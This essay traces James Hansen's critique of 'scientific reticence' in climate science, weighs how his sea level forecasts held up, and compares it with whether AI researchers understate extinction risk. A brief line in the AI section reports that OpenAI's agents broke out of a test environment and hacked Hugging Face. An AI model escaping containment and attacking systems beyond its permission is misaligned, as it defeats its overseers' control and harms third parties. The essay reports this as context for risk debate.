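# James Hansen's "scientific reticence" and how bluntly AI researchers should warn

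## What did Hansen mean by "scientific reticence"?

Scientific reticence is scientists' reluctance to state publicly a danger they privately think is serious. The American climate scientist James Hansen named it in 2007 because he believed it was keeping the public from hearing how far the sea might rise. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and they face a similar choice about how plainly to say so. Hansen was writing only about climate, and mostly from his own experience.

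Hansen trained as a physicist and astronomer, began his career studying the clouds of Venus, and went on to head NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. He became known to the public on 23 June 1988, when he told a US Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that it was starting to raise the odds of heat waves. Afterwards he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling so much". He recalls in *1988* (2021), part of a draft memoir, that he had written the line on a separate sheet and almost forgot to use it. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

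### The lawyer's question

Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, traced the idea to a court case in which carmakers sued to overturn California's rules on vehicle emissions. Hansen testified that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century under business as usual, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep growing every year. Under questioning he conceded that he was not a glaciologist. The carmakers' lawyer then challenged him to "name one" glaciologist who publicly agreed with him.

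He could not at that moment. This dismayed him, because in conversations and emails the relevant scientists had seemed deeply concerned about what continued warming would do to the ice sheets. The explanation that came to mind was "scientific reticence", and he could see how lame it would sound in court.

The episode is weak evidence of reticence. The lawyer wanted the name of someone who agreed with a specific claim, that sea level would rise more than a metre within the century, and a glaciologist could be very worried about the ice without thinking that much rise likely.

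### Why a scientist would hold back

Hansen suspected what he called the John Mercer effect. Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, warned in Nature in 1978 that warming from fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, much of which rests on bedrock below sea level, and raise the sea by about five metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained authority by doing so, although it was not obvious at the time who was right.

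Other accounts support Hansen in part. In Cashen's *John H. Mercer*, a profile from Ohio State's polar research centre, Mercer's protégé Lonnie Thompson recalls that colleagues labelled Mercer an alarmist and that he failed to get funding. Some glaciologists compared his work to a "grade B movie". The historian Spencer Weart gives a milder picture in *Ice Sheets, Rising Seas, Floods* (2025), a history from the American Institute of Physics. Mercer first raised the danger in 1968, in an obscure conference report, and did little to press it on colleagues in person. After the Nature article, he and two allies argued their case to a group of experts at Annapolis in April 1979. Most of the group thought a collapse would take centuries. Three experts explained why in a published review, but conceded that a five-metre rise in sea level within a century was possible and that Mercer's warning "cannot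 be dismissed lightly". That reads like honest disagreement about timing. Hansen had only his own impression as evidence that younger scientists saw how Mercer was treated and learned to keep quiet.

Hansen had lost funding himself. In 1981 he and six colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the likely effects of carbon dioxide, which concluded that the world might not want to burn all its coal. The US Department of Energy then broke a promise to keep funding his group at $230,000 a year, and its managers cited published criticisms of the paper. Hansen (2017) writes in *Scientific Reticence* that other researchers could see that grants went more readily to people who stressed how uncertain the science was and how much more research it needed.

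Ichtiaque Rasool, who later became chief scientist of NASA's Earth science programme, described the opposite incentive in 1983, writing that some scientists play up the worst case to catch the attention of those who control funding. Both incentives could exist, since alarm may bring money to a whole field while hurting the person who raises it. Hansen allowed for this in 2007, when he wrote that drawing attention to the danger may or may not have helped the field but surely did not help Mercer. One cancelled grant is not enough evidence to tell which pressure is stronger.

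Hansen also criticized journals, which he thought accept papers more readily if their claims don't go too far and they include plenty of caveats. He called caveats essential to science. But he worried that the habit of changing one's view in small steps, as each new piece of evidence arrives, suits research better than it suits warning about a danger that leaves little time to act.

The remaining cause is timing. A scientist who cries wolf suffers for it soon, while the harm of keeping silent lies decades off. In 2007 Hansen argued that scientists, like other people, give too little weight to delayed consequences. In his memoir's version, reviewers of papers and grant proposals punish crying wolf at once, and nobody punishes silence. That version is stronger because it would apply even to a perfectly patient scientist.

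All these pressures come from within science, and they lead scientists to hold back without being ordered to. Hansen had also faced censorship from outside. In May 1989 the White House budget office ordered him to add a paragraph to his Senate testimony warning that his findings were not "reliable predictions". He alerted Senator Al Gore, who made a public issue of it.

### Did his colleagues privately agree?

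The night after that hearing, Hansen drove to a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, that centred on his 1988 testimony. Richard Kerr covered it for Science under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people there would say "the greenhouse warming is probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". These remarks are the best evidence of reticence in Hansen's 2007 article. He adds that a friend from his home town, who had congratulated him on the testimony, saw Kerr's piece and felt bad for him. As a reader outside the field, the friend had mistaken the experts' reluctance to speak for disagreement and believed they had shown Hansen to be wrong.

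Still, "probably there" is much weaker than what Hansen had told the Senate. He said he was 99 per cent confident the warming trend was real and highly confident of its cause. Kerr reported that the critics minded the missing qualifiers more than the conclusion. Someone who thinks a claim is probably true can object to hearing it called nearly certain without hiding a belief. But *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), an article on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, concluded that Hansen had been correct to say in 1988 that greenhouse warming was already detectable. The hedging his colleagues wanted would have given senators a weaker message than the facts supported.

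Eighteen years later, Hansen had less evidence of reticence about ice sheets. He had the conversations and emails, and a remark from a field glaciologist who looked at a moulin, a shaft that carries meltwater down into the Greenland ice, and said that "the whole damned ice sheet" was going to go down it. Hansen concluded that his views were not far from those of most, "or at least much", of the relevant scientific community. But he admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed, and he conceded the point to the carmakers.

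### The range of 18 to 59 centimetres

A few months before Hansen's article appeared, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reports the agreed findings of climate science, projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of mountain glaciers, and the balance between snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. It left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow towards the sea, because the panel found no basis in the published literature for estimating it. The IPCC (2007) noted the omission in the table's heading and said that faster flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper end of the range. It also warned in its summary for policymakers that it could not rule out larger values.

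Many journalists took the range as good news, since the panel's previous report had gone up to 88 cm. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation at the IPCC's meeting in Paris, explained on RealClimate (2007) that the two figures were not directly comparable, because the older one included an allowance for uncertainty about Greenland's ice flow and the new one did not. The new range assumed that the ice flow observed in 1993–2003 would stay constant for the rest of the century. In the scenario with the most warming, this accounted for about 3 cm of a central total of about 40 cm. Rahmstorf thought the assumption had no scientific basis. His delegation proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it in the text, so that readers could see what the figures left out, but found no support.

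Hansen objected that if an official body gives exact figures for part of a problem but declines to quantify the most important part, the public will assume the figures cover the whole problem. He wrote that people who read the figures this way would conclude that the ice sheets would survive business as usual for a thousand years or more. But he thought it nearly certain that sea level would rise several metres within a century, and offered an illustrative calculation in which it rose five metres.

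Hansen quoted the IPCC authors' answer. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, told Kerr that many people had wanted them to extrapolate, but that they had refused because they did not know enough. Admitting ignorance in a scientific report is respectable, but readers who find no number tend to assume it is zero, as much of the press did.

### Why waiting is costly

Hansen thought this kind of caution could do harm because society could not wait for proof of sea level rise and then stop it. The ocean, the ice and the energy industry all respond slowly. The deep ocean keeps warming after greenhouse gases stop increasing, so it keeps melting the floating ice shelves that hold back the ice behind them. Energy infrastructure can take decades to replace.

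Feedbacks, in which a change causes more of the same change, then speed up the loss. Wet ice is darker than snow, so it absorbs more sunlight and melts further. Meltwater runs down through the ice and lubricates its base. As the surface of an ice sheet sinks, it meets warmer air. Hansen pointed to Larsen B, an ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula that collapsed suddenly. Glaciers far inland then began to flow faster.

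Visible damage therefore lags behind the damage already on its way, and a scientist who waits for incontrovertible evidence may get it only when much of the sea level rise can no longer be stopped. This counts against the most natural defence of caution, that scientists can always raise the alarm later. The argument depends on how quickly ice sheets respond to warming. Some glaciologists had models in which the response takes thousands of years, so they had less reason to hurry. Hansen thought those models left out important processes, but he did not accuse these colleagues of hiding anything.

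Hansen wrote that reticence is "fine for the IPCC", whose reports need the consent of most of the world's governments and owe much of their authority to extreme care. Individual scientists could stay in their comfort zone. His modest remedy was to also have a study by the US National Academy of Sciences, like its earlier reports on global warming, in which leading scientists would hear the evidence on ice sheets and promptly publish their understanding in plain language, with caveats. He said he welcomed other suggestions. In the abstract of a later talk, *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2015), he again called caution essential and objected only to too much of it.

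### Silence, softened wording and low estimates

Within a few months he was calling reticence "dangerous, and wrong", and using the word more broadly. It can mean staying silent in public, softening what one says, or arriving at estimates that are too low. The courtroom and secret ballot examples both concern silence, while the quarrel that provoked him in 2016 was about wording.

Hansen (2016), in *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, described submitting a paper with 18 co-authors to *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* under a title that called 2°C of global warming "highly dangerous". One referee found the title journalistic, and another preferred "potentially dangerous". Hansen offered to drop "highly" but defended "dangerous" with an analogy. Someone who sees loiterers on a dark street known for robberies, one of them apparently holding a blackjack, will call the street dangerous without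 being certain of a mugging. The editor advised him to leave the analogy out of his official reply, and eventually told him to change "is dangerous" to "could be dangerous". Hansen agreed because he wanted the paper out in time for a court case, and he softened the abstract to match. He was disappointed, since anyone could conclude that warming "could be" dangerous "with little or no research".

A few years earlier, an editorial board member at another journal had told Hansen that "dangerous" was normative, meaning that using it requires judging how much harm is acceptable. The objection is worth considering, because physics cannot settle that question. But "could be dangerous" involves the same judgment and only adds doubt, so a reader of the new title would think the authors were less sure than they were.

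The paper received few citations, and five of the six experts a science reporter consulted advised against covering it. In 2017 Hansen considered whether reticence was to blame but was "not convinced that it is the whole story", since leading experts had presumably looked at all the evidence. They may have thought him mistaken, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from reticence.

Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argued that reticence affects the substance of what scientists say as well as the style, and that both Hansen and the people who warn against crying wolf miss this. They cited Brysse and co-authors (2013), who proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama" and found that projections of key climate indicators had tended to be too low. A scientist who publishes such a projection may be reporting what she believes, so urging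 her to speak up would only draw more attention to a figure that is too low. Rahmstorf had noticed a possible example of underestimation in the models behind the 18 to 59 cm range. For 1961–2003 they gave a sea-level rise of 1.2 mm a year, but measurements showed 1.8. He tried and failed to get this into the IPCC's summary, though he noted in RealClimate that it did not prove the models would underestimate future rise.

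## Did climate scientists understate the danger, and was Hansen right about sea level?

Climate scientists seem to have been too cautious about sea level, and Hansen, their best-known critic, seems to have gone too far the other way. Climate scientists in the 1990s projected the total rise fairly well but underestimated the ice sheets' share of it. Hansen expected the ice sheets to lose mass faster and faster, but so far their losses have fallen behind the schedule he sketched in 2007.

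### Early projections and what followed

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues checked the charge that climate scientists exaggerate. They gathered other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements. The clearest underestimate was of sea level rise. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than in any of the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report.

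Other results were less one-sided. Temperatures had risen roughly as the IPCC projected in its second, third and fourth reports, but its first, in 1990, had projected too much warming and sea level rise. The IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a later panel of ten experts. Brysse and colleagues also pointed out that no IPCC projection included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. They concluded that the IPCC's projections had usually been about right or too low, and seldom too high. But two of the reviews they relied on used much the same data, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

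### Why the errors might lean one way

Between 2008 and 2011, two of the four authors interviewed scientists who worked on the ozone layer and on the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ozone case shows the harm a false alarm can do. After its researchers found very high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine, NASA warned in a February 1992 press release that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open over the Arctic that spring. But the late winter was warm, the cloud particles that the reactions need did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, a hole comparable to some of Antarctica's did open over the Arctic.

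Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made others more careful. This is better evidence of reticence than Hansen had in 2007, because it comes from people other than him and concerns a gap between what scientists believed and what they published. But it is still the impression of two scientists, both known for their work on ozone.

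The West Antarctic case concerns the IPCC's projection of 18 to 59 cm of sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues say the IPCC's authors had four choices. They could use the existing ice sheet models with caveats, set out several rough estimates, present their figures as a probable minimum, or assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate. They chose the last option, which was the least alarming. Several of them said in interviews that this was the best judgment they could make with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues thought it at least as plausible that they had been too cautious, but granted that it was too early to know.

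Hansen had suggested that scientists stay quiet because they don't want to be slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues replied that this would not explain why the errors tend to be underestimates, since an underestimate is wrong too. They blamed the scientific norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism, dispassion and moderation. A frightening result provokes emotion, which scientists have learned to distrust, so they ask for more evidence before accepting the result. Statistical convention adds to the bias, because it sets a stricter limit on the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there than on the risk of missing a real one.

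To show that politics was not the only cause, they pointed to the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the idea in the 1980s partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry had a stake in the answer. The parallel is suggestive, but the idea was also new, and scientists would have asked for strong evidence for a new hypothesis even if it were undramatic.

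### Pielke's objection

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, had made one of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues used. In a blog post of 15 February 2013, "Science is the Shortcut", Pielke (2013) argued that their evidence showed almost nothing. By his count, sea level had risen less than the IPCC projected in 1990 and more than it projected in the next two reports, while temperatures fitted the projections in all four reports. The 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and anyone could pick a few that overstated the danger, such as its claim about melting Himalayan glaciers. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, had said that the mistakes found in that report all seemed to make climate change look more serious. Pielke also objected that readers who believe scientists always understate the danger can assume things are much worse than any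 report says, without looking at the evidence.

Pielke's point about selection is sound, and Brysse and colleagues had said they covered only a small share of all climate projections. His counterexamples are weaker. The Himalayan error came from the IPCC's volume on climate impacts, while Brysse and colleagues' claim was mainly about its volume on physical science. Pielke also noted that temperatures were then at the low end of the models' range. Warming has since sped up, as Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found in a study described in AGU's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026). A decade or so of data can mislead in either direction, and the sea level comparison in the "least drama" study covered only 14 years.

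Pielke sat on the editorial board of the journal that had published the study. Five days after his post, the journal asked him to step down. Its editor, Neil Adger, cited Pielke's "waning interest" and three reviews he had declined, and did not address the criticism. Pielke left it to readers to decide whether the two events were connected. If they were, a scientist was asked to leave for disputing the claim that his colleagues were too cautious, which is the reverse of what Hansen described.

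### Thirty years of sea level

In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues used a longer record, comparing 30 years of satellite measurements with a projection that the IPCC published in 1996. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC had thought a rise of almost 8 cm most likely, and the sea rose about 9 cm. That is a much smaller miss than the one Brysse and colleagues reported for the 2001 projection.

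The IPCC's estimate for the ice sheets was much less accurate, at more than 2 cm too low. Since the total was only a little over 1 cm too low, the IPCC must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm, so the total was close partly by luck. The ice sheets' contribution could also grow the most. But the low estimate does not show that anyone held back. In the mid-1990s, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilize Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice later flowed into the sea faster than they had foreseen.

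Newer projections do not show the same tendency to be too low. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) found that projections of total sea level were too high in some regions and too low in others. The regional projections tended to overestimate the part that comes from water added to the ocean, which includes melting ice. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a norm of reticence still lowers estimates of melting.

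Hansen saw a sign of bias in how sea level projections had changed. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later physicists corrected it in small steps because they looked harder for mistakes when a result was far from his. Hansen and Sato (2012), in *Update of Greenland Ice Sheet Mass Loss*, suggested that sea level projections might be creeping up in the same way, from a few tens of centimetres in 2007 to about a metre five years later. The projections seem to have stopped creeping up since then. *Evolution of 21st century sealevel projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* reports good agreement between the median projections that the IPCC published in 2013, 2019 and 2021.

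### Five metres by 2095

Hansen got his own figure by supposing that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade (1, 2, 4, 8 cm and so on). The total after *n* decades is then 2ⁿ − 1 cm, which gives 511 cm after nine decades, in 2095. Only 31 cm of this comes by 2055, and about half comes in the last decade. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time, but in *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (2007) he offered to bet "$1000 to a doughnut" that doubling would turn out far more accurate than a straight line.

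On this schedule the ice sheets should have added 2 cm to sea level between 2015 and 2025. It takes about 360 billion tonnes of ice to raise the sea by 1 mm, so they would have had to lose about 720 billion tonnes a year. In 2012, Hansen and Sato used satellite gravity measurements and other methods to estimate that Greenland had recently been losing about 360 billion tonnes a year and West Antarctica 100 to 200 billion. Hansen and Kharecha acknowledged in *Global Warming Has Accelerated. Why?* (2025) that the rate of ice melt "did not increase in the past decade". If so, the ice sheets added between 1 cm, which Hansen had assumed for the previous decade, and about 1.5 cm.

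The first doubling therefore did not come on time. Lower emissions cannot explain this, because *Warning! This “Colorful Chart” is Censored by IPCC* (Hansen, Kharecha and Morgan, 2025) says that the heating effect of greenhouse gases has grown almost as fast as in the IPCC's most extreme scenario. The admission may not cover all the ice. *Global Warming Acceleration and Recovery* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) made the same admission a few days earlier, while discussing meltwater entering the North Atlantic. That meltwater comes mainly from Greenland, whereas the collapse Hansen feared most was in West Antarctica.

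One decade of slower ice loss than Hansen projected can be evidence against his timing without ruling out exponential growth. If the ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level again in 2015–2025 and their contribution starts doubling each decade now, the total by 2095 would be 256 cm, half of Hansen's figure and still a catastrophe for coastal cities. Ice loss also varies from year to year, and the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a straight line. Hansen and Sato found in 2012 that exponential and linear curves fitted Greenland's losses equally well, and wrote that it was "too early to tell" which was right.

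The evidence is stronger against the shorter doubling times that Hansen and his colleagues considered. If Greenland's losses had doubled every five years, they would have quadrupled in a decade and been on course to raise the sea by 5 m by 2057. The ten-year doubling time will soon face a harder test, because it requires the ice sheets alone to raise the sea by 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, or 4 mm a year. Since 2018 the sea has risen only about 3.8 mm a year from all causes.

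In Hansen and Sato's simulations, meltwater and icebergs also cooled the surrounding ocean enough to slow the loss of ice once the sea had risen by about a metre. This slowdown makes nine uninterrupted doublings less likely, but it did not reassure Hansen and Sato, who expected stronger storms and coastlines that would keep moving inland for centuries.

### How fast the ice can reach the sea

In 2008 Tad Pfeffer and two colleagues instead asked how quickly ice could physically pass through the glaciers that drain Greenland and West Antarctica. They concluded that a rise of more than 2 m by 2100 was untenable, and that even 2 m would require every variable to reach an extreme value quickly. They thought 80 cm more plausible. RealClimate (2008) said these were the highest estimates for 2100 published so far. So the calculation that ruled out Hansen's five metres also implied that the IPCC's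 range was much too low.

Hansen and Sato objected that Pfeffer's team had assumed glaciers would flow no faster than the fastest seen in recent decades, although the coming warming would far exceed anything in that record. They thought the limit might have some relevance to Greenland but little to Antarctica, whose ice shelves might not survive. At Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica, the line where the ice begins to float had already retreated 30 km inland, into deeper water. This is a good reason to doubt that 2 m is a hard limit, but it does not show that 5 m is likely.

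The IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely sea level rise by 2100 of 28 to 55 cm with very low emissions and 63 to 101 cm with very high ones, relative to the 1995–2014 average. It also describes a low-likelihood, high-impact case, which the panel says it cannot rule out, in which very high emissions and poorly understood ice sheet processes bring the rise close to 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150. The IPCC therefore treats Hansen's five metres as possible but unlikely, and puts it about half a century later than he did.

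His forecast in the California court that seas would rise more than a metre this century has held up better, since the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions now reaches about a metre. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers warn that ice sheet models may still underestimate the rise, and that governments may need to prepare for at least a metre.

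### The quarrel in 2025 and 2026

In 2007 Hansen called reticence fine for the IPCC, but he no longer does. He complains that its 2021 report never mentions his 2016 paper, which concluded that continued high emissions would probably raise the sea by several metres within about a century and shut down the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat north. In February 2025 he wrote that the IPCC had "blackballed" the paper, and in November he wrote that the IPCC seems to think it need not follow the scientific method. Rogers's *The Danger of “Reticence on Steroids”* reports that in December Hansen described the climate community's stance as "scientific reticence on steroids".

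The complaint about the omission is fair, since the IPCC could have cited the paper and explained why it disagreed. But Hansen and Kharecha themselves quote a scientific objection to the paper. Fifteen authors from leading modelling groups judged the amount of meltwater in Hansen's simulations unrealistic. They put the chance that the circulation would collapse below 1 per cent if warming stays under about 5°C. Hansen answers that the melting observed over the past 20 years was similar to what he had assumed, and that the other groups' models add too little meltwater. But his prediction depends on melting accelerating, and a match averaged over 20 years is weak evidence about whether it will. He expects the recent jump in global temperature to cause the acceleration.

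The wider dispute is about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C and Hansen's is about 4.5°C. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) say they are more than 99 per cent confident that the true value is substantially above the IPCC's. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) complained that several prominent modellers had responded with personal criticism and ignored the science. As a public test, they predicted that 2026 would break the temperature record.

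Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist whose rival forecast Hansen and his colleagues had mocked, replied in August in *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (The Climate Brink, 2026). He conceded that Hansen had predicted a record earlier and more confidently, and that a record had become more likely. He gave 2026 about a 65 per cent chance of a record in the NASA dataset that Hansen uses, and about 32 per cent in the average of six datasets. He had raised his odds mostly because of forecasts of a very strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A simple statistical model with the long-term trend and an El Niño gave nearly the same forecast for 2027 as Hansen's theory, so one or two hot years could not show which explanation was right, and would be even weaker evidence of how fast ice sheets collapse.

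Hausfather estimated climate sensitivity at about 3.5°C and noted that Hansen's estimate falls within the 2 to 5°C range that the IPCC considers very likely. It is hard to call Hausfather reticent, since he published a figure above the IPCC's best estimate and said he expects measurements of the Earth's energy balance, and temperatures in the years after the El Niño, to settle the matter.

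## Do AI researchers say less in public than they believe?

Some senior people at AI companies may well say less in public than they believe, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one former employee. Surveys do not suggest that AI researchers in general are hiding great alarm. In a survey that does not publish names, the typical researcher gives lower odds of disaster than the researchers who have warned most bluntly do.

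### From climate to AI

Few texts about AI mention Hansen. The closest argument to his is on a page of Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda for keeping AI from causing human extinction. They counted poor discussion of the risk as a hazard in itself, because people who can't talk sensibly about a danger are less likely to avoid it.

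Critch and Krueger's first worry was that if people raised too many alarms that turned out to be unreasonable, the whole subject could come to seem inflammatory. They also feared that the subject would remind people of science fiction, or become tied to political parties as climate change has. They cited the "least drama" study for the idea that climate scientists may underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. That idea is closer to Hansen's view than to the study's main explanation, that norms shape what scientists conclude in the first place. Critch and Krueger wanted someone to keep track of whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views, to each other and to the public. They had no technical proposal for this and suggested that social scientists take it up.

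Three years later, in the magazine comment *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger asked why more experts were not speaking up. He had once assumed that AI researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but after ten years in the field he thought the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. Another obstacle was that no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

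The researchers Krueger describes don't privately think the danger is serious, so they aren't reticent in Hansen's sense. If Krueger is right, they underrate the danger out of habit and training. Urging them to speak their minds would only lead them to reassure the public more.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon made a charge much closer to Hansen's. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

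Coxon wrote in one of the posts, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, just as they cannot check the emails and conversations with glaciologists that Hansen reported.

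Coxon's other claims were fairly measured. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure of competition, and said researchers who saw the hazards kept working because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills (2026) in the Axios story *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

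Under questioning, Hansen could not name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him. But within an hour and a half, Coxon had public agreement from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

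Others followed. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for literal extinction but found the pace "frankly terrifying". Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Later that month Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". His video testimony was one of a series collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and described by Reuters in *AI researchers warn companies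 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

The replies are good evidence that a number of people inside the companies are badly worried, but weaker evidence that anyone had been softening their words. People who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to reply to him. Zeteo wrote that the researchers agreed with Coxon as if they had long known the dangers and "had been holding it in". Some may have been, but others may have spoken up soon after becoming more worried, in which case they weren't hiding anything. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Christiano's "now" suggests that he had recently become more worried.

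Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Four days after the resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction was "unacceptable" and that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, given everything happening with safety. When an interviewer asked whether the chance was 10 per cent, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), a Reuters story. The story dated that risk to the end of the decade, whereas Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years.

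Altman's refusal to give a number resembles the IPCC authors' refusal to extrapolate the flow of the ice sheets. It may be evasion or honest ignorance. His refusal was less misleading than the IPCC's range, because nobody who hears a risk called unacceptable will assume it is zero.

### A carefully worded statement

A better example of mild wording came before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about AI that automates AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

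The statement does not mention extinction, and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories might have had the regulatory climate in mind. A reader of the statement alone would not have guessed that the head of alignment science at one of these companies put the chance of human extinction above one in ten.

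But a statement signed by more than a thousand people can include only what all of them accept, and some of them probably thought extinction very unlikely. Hansen made the same allowance for the IPCC in 2007. Some individuals were blunter. In an undated *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who had been at OpenAI for almost five years wrote that pacing progress more carefully would not be enough. If language models become able to act free of human control, he expected them to "probably do something extreme and destroy humanity in the process".

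### What researchers answer in surveys

Hansen had only one participant's guess about how climate scientists would vote in a secret ballot. Surveys of AI researchers come closer to an actual ballot. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

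That is a large number for human extinction, though the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Researchers were already giving such estimates in 2016. In a survey from that year, quoted by Critch and Krueger, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would have an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example.

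A team at University College London got a very different impression by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Hype, at 5.1 per cent, also ranked above existential risk.

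Karanam's title continues "Our survey suggests not", which is more than the answers can show. A researcher can take several dangers seriously while naming only one as her main worry. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95 per cent chance that it will flood elections with lies, she may well name the lies, and the team would count her as mainly worried about misinformation. The 3.4 per cent also leaves out related fears. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, 2 per cent the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1 per cent the loss of human agency. Together with the 3.4 per cent, these make up about a tenth of the answers at most.

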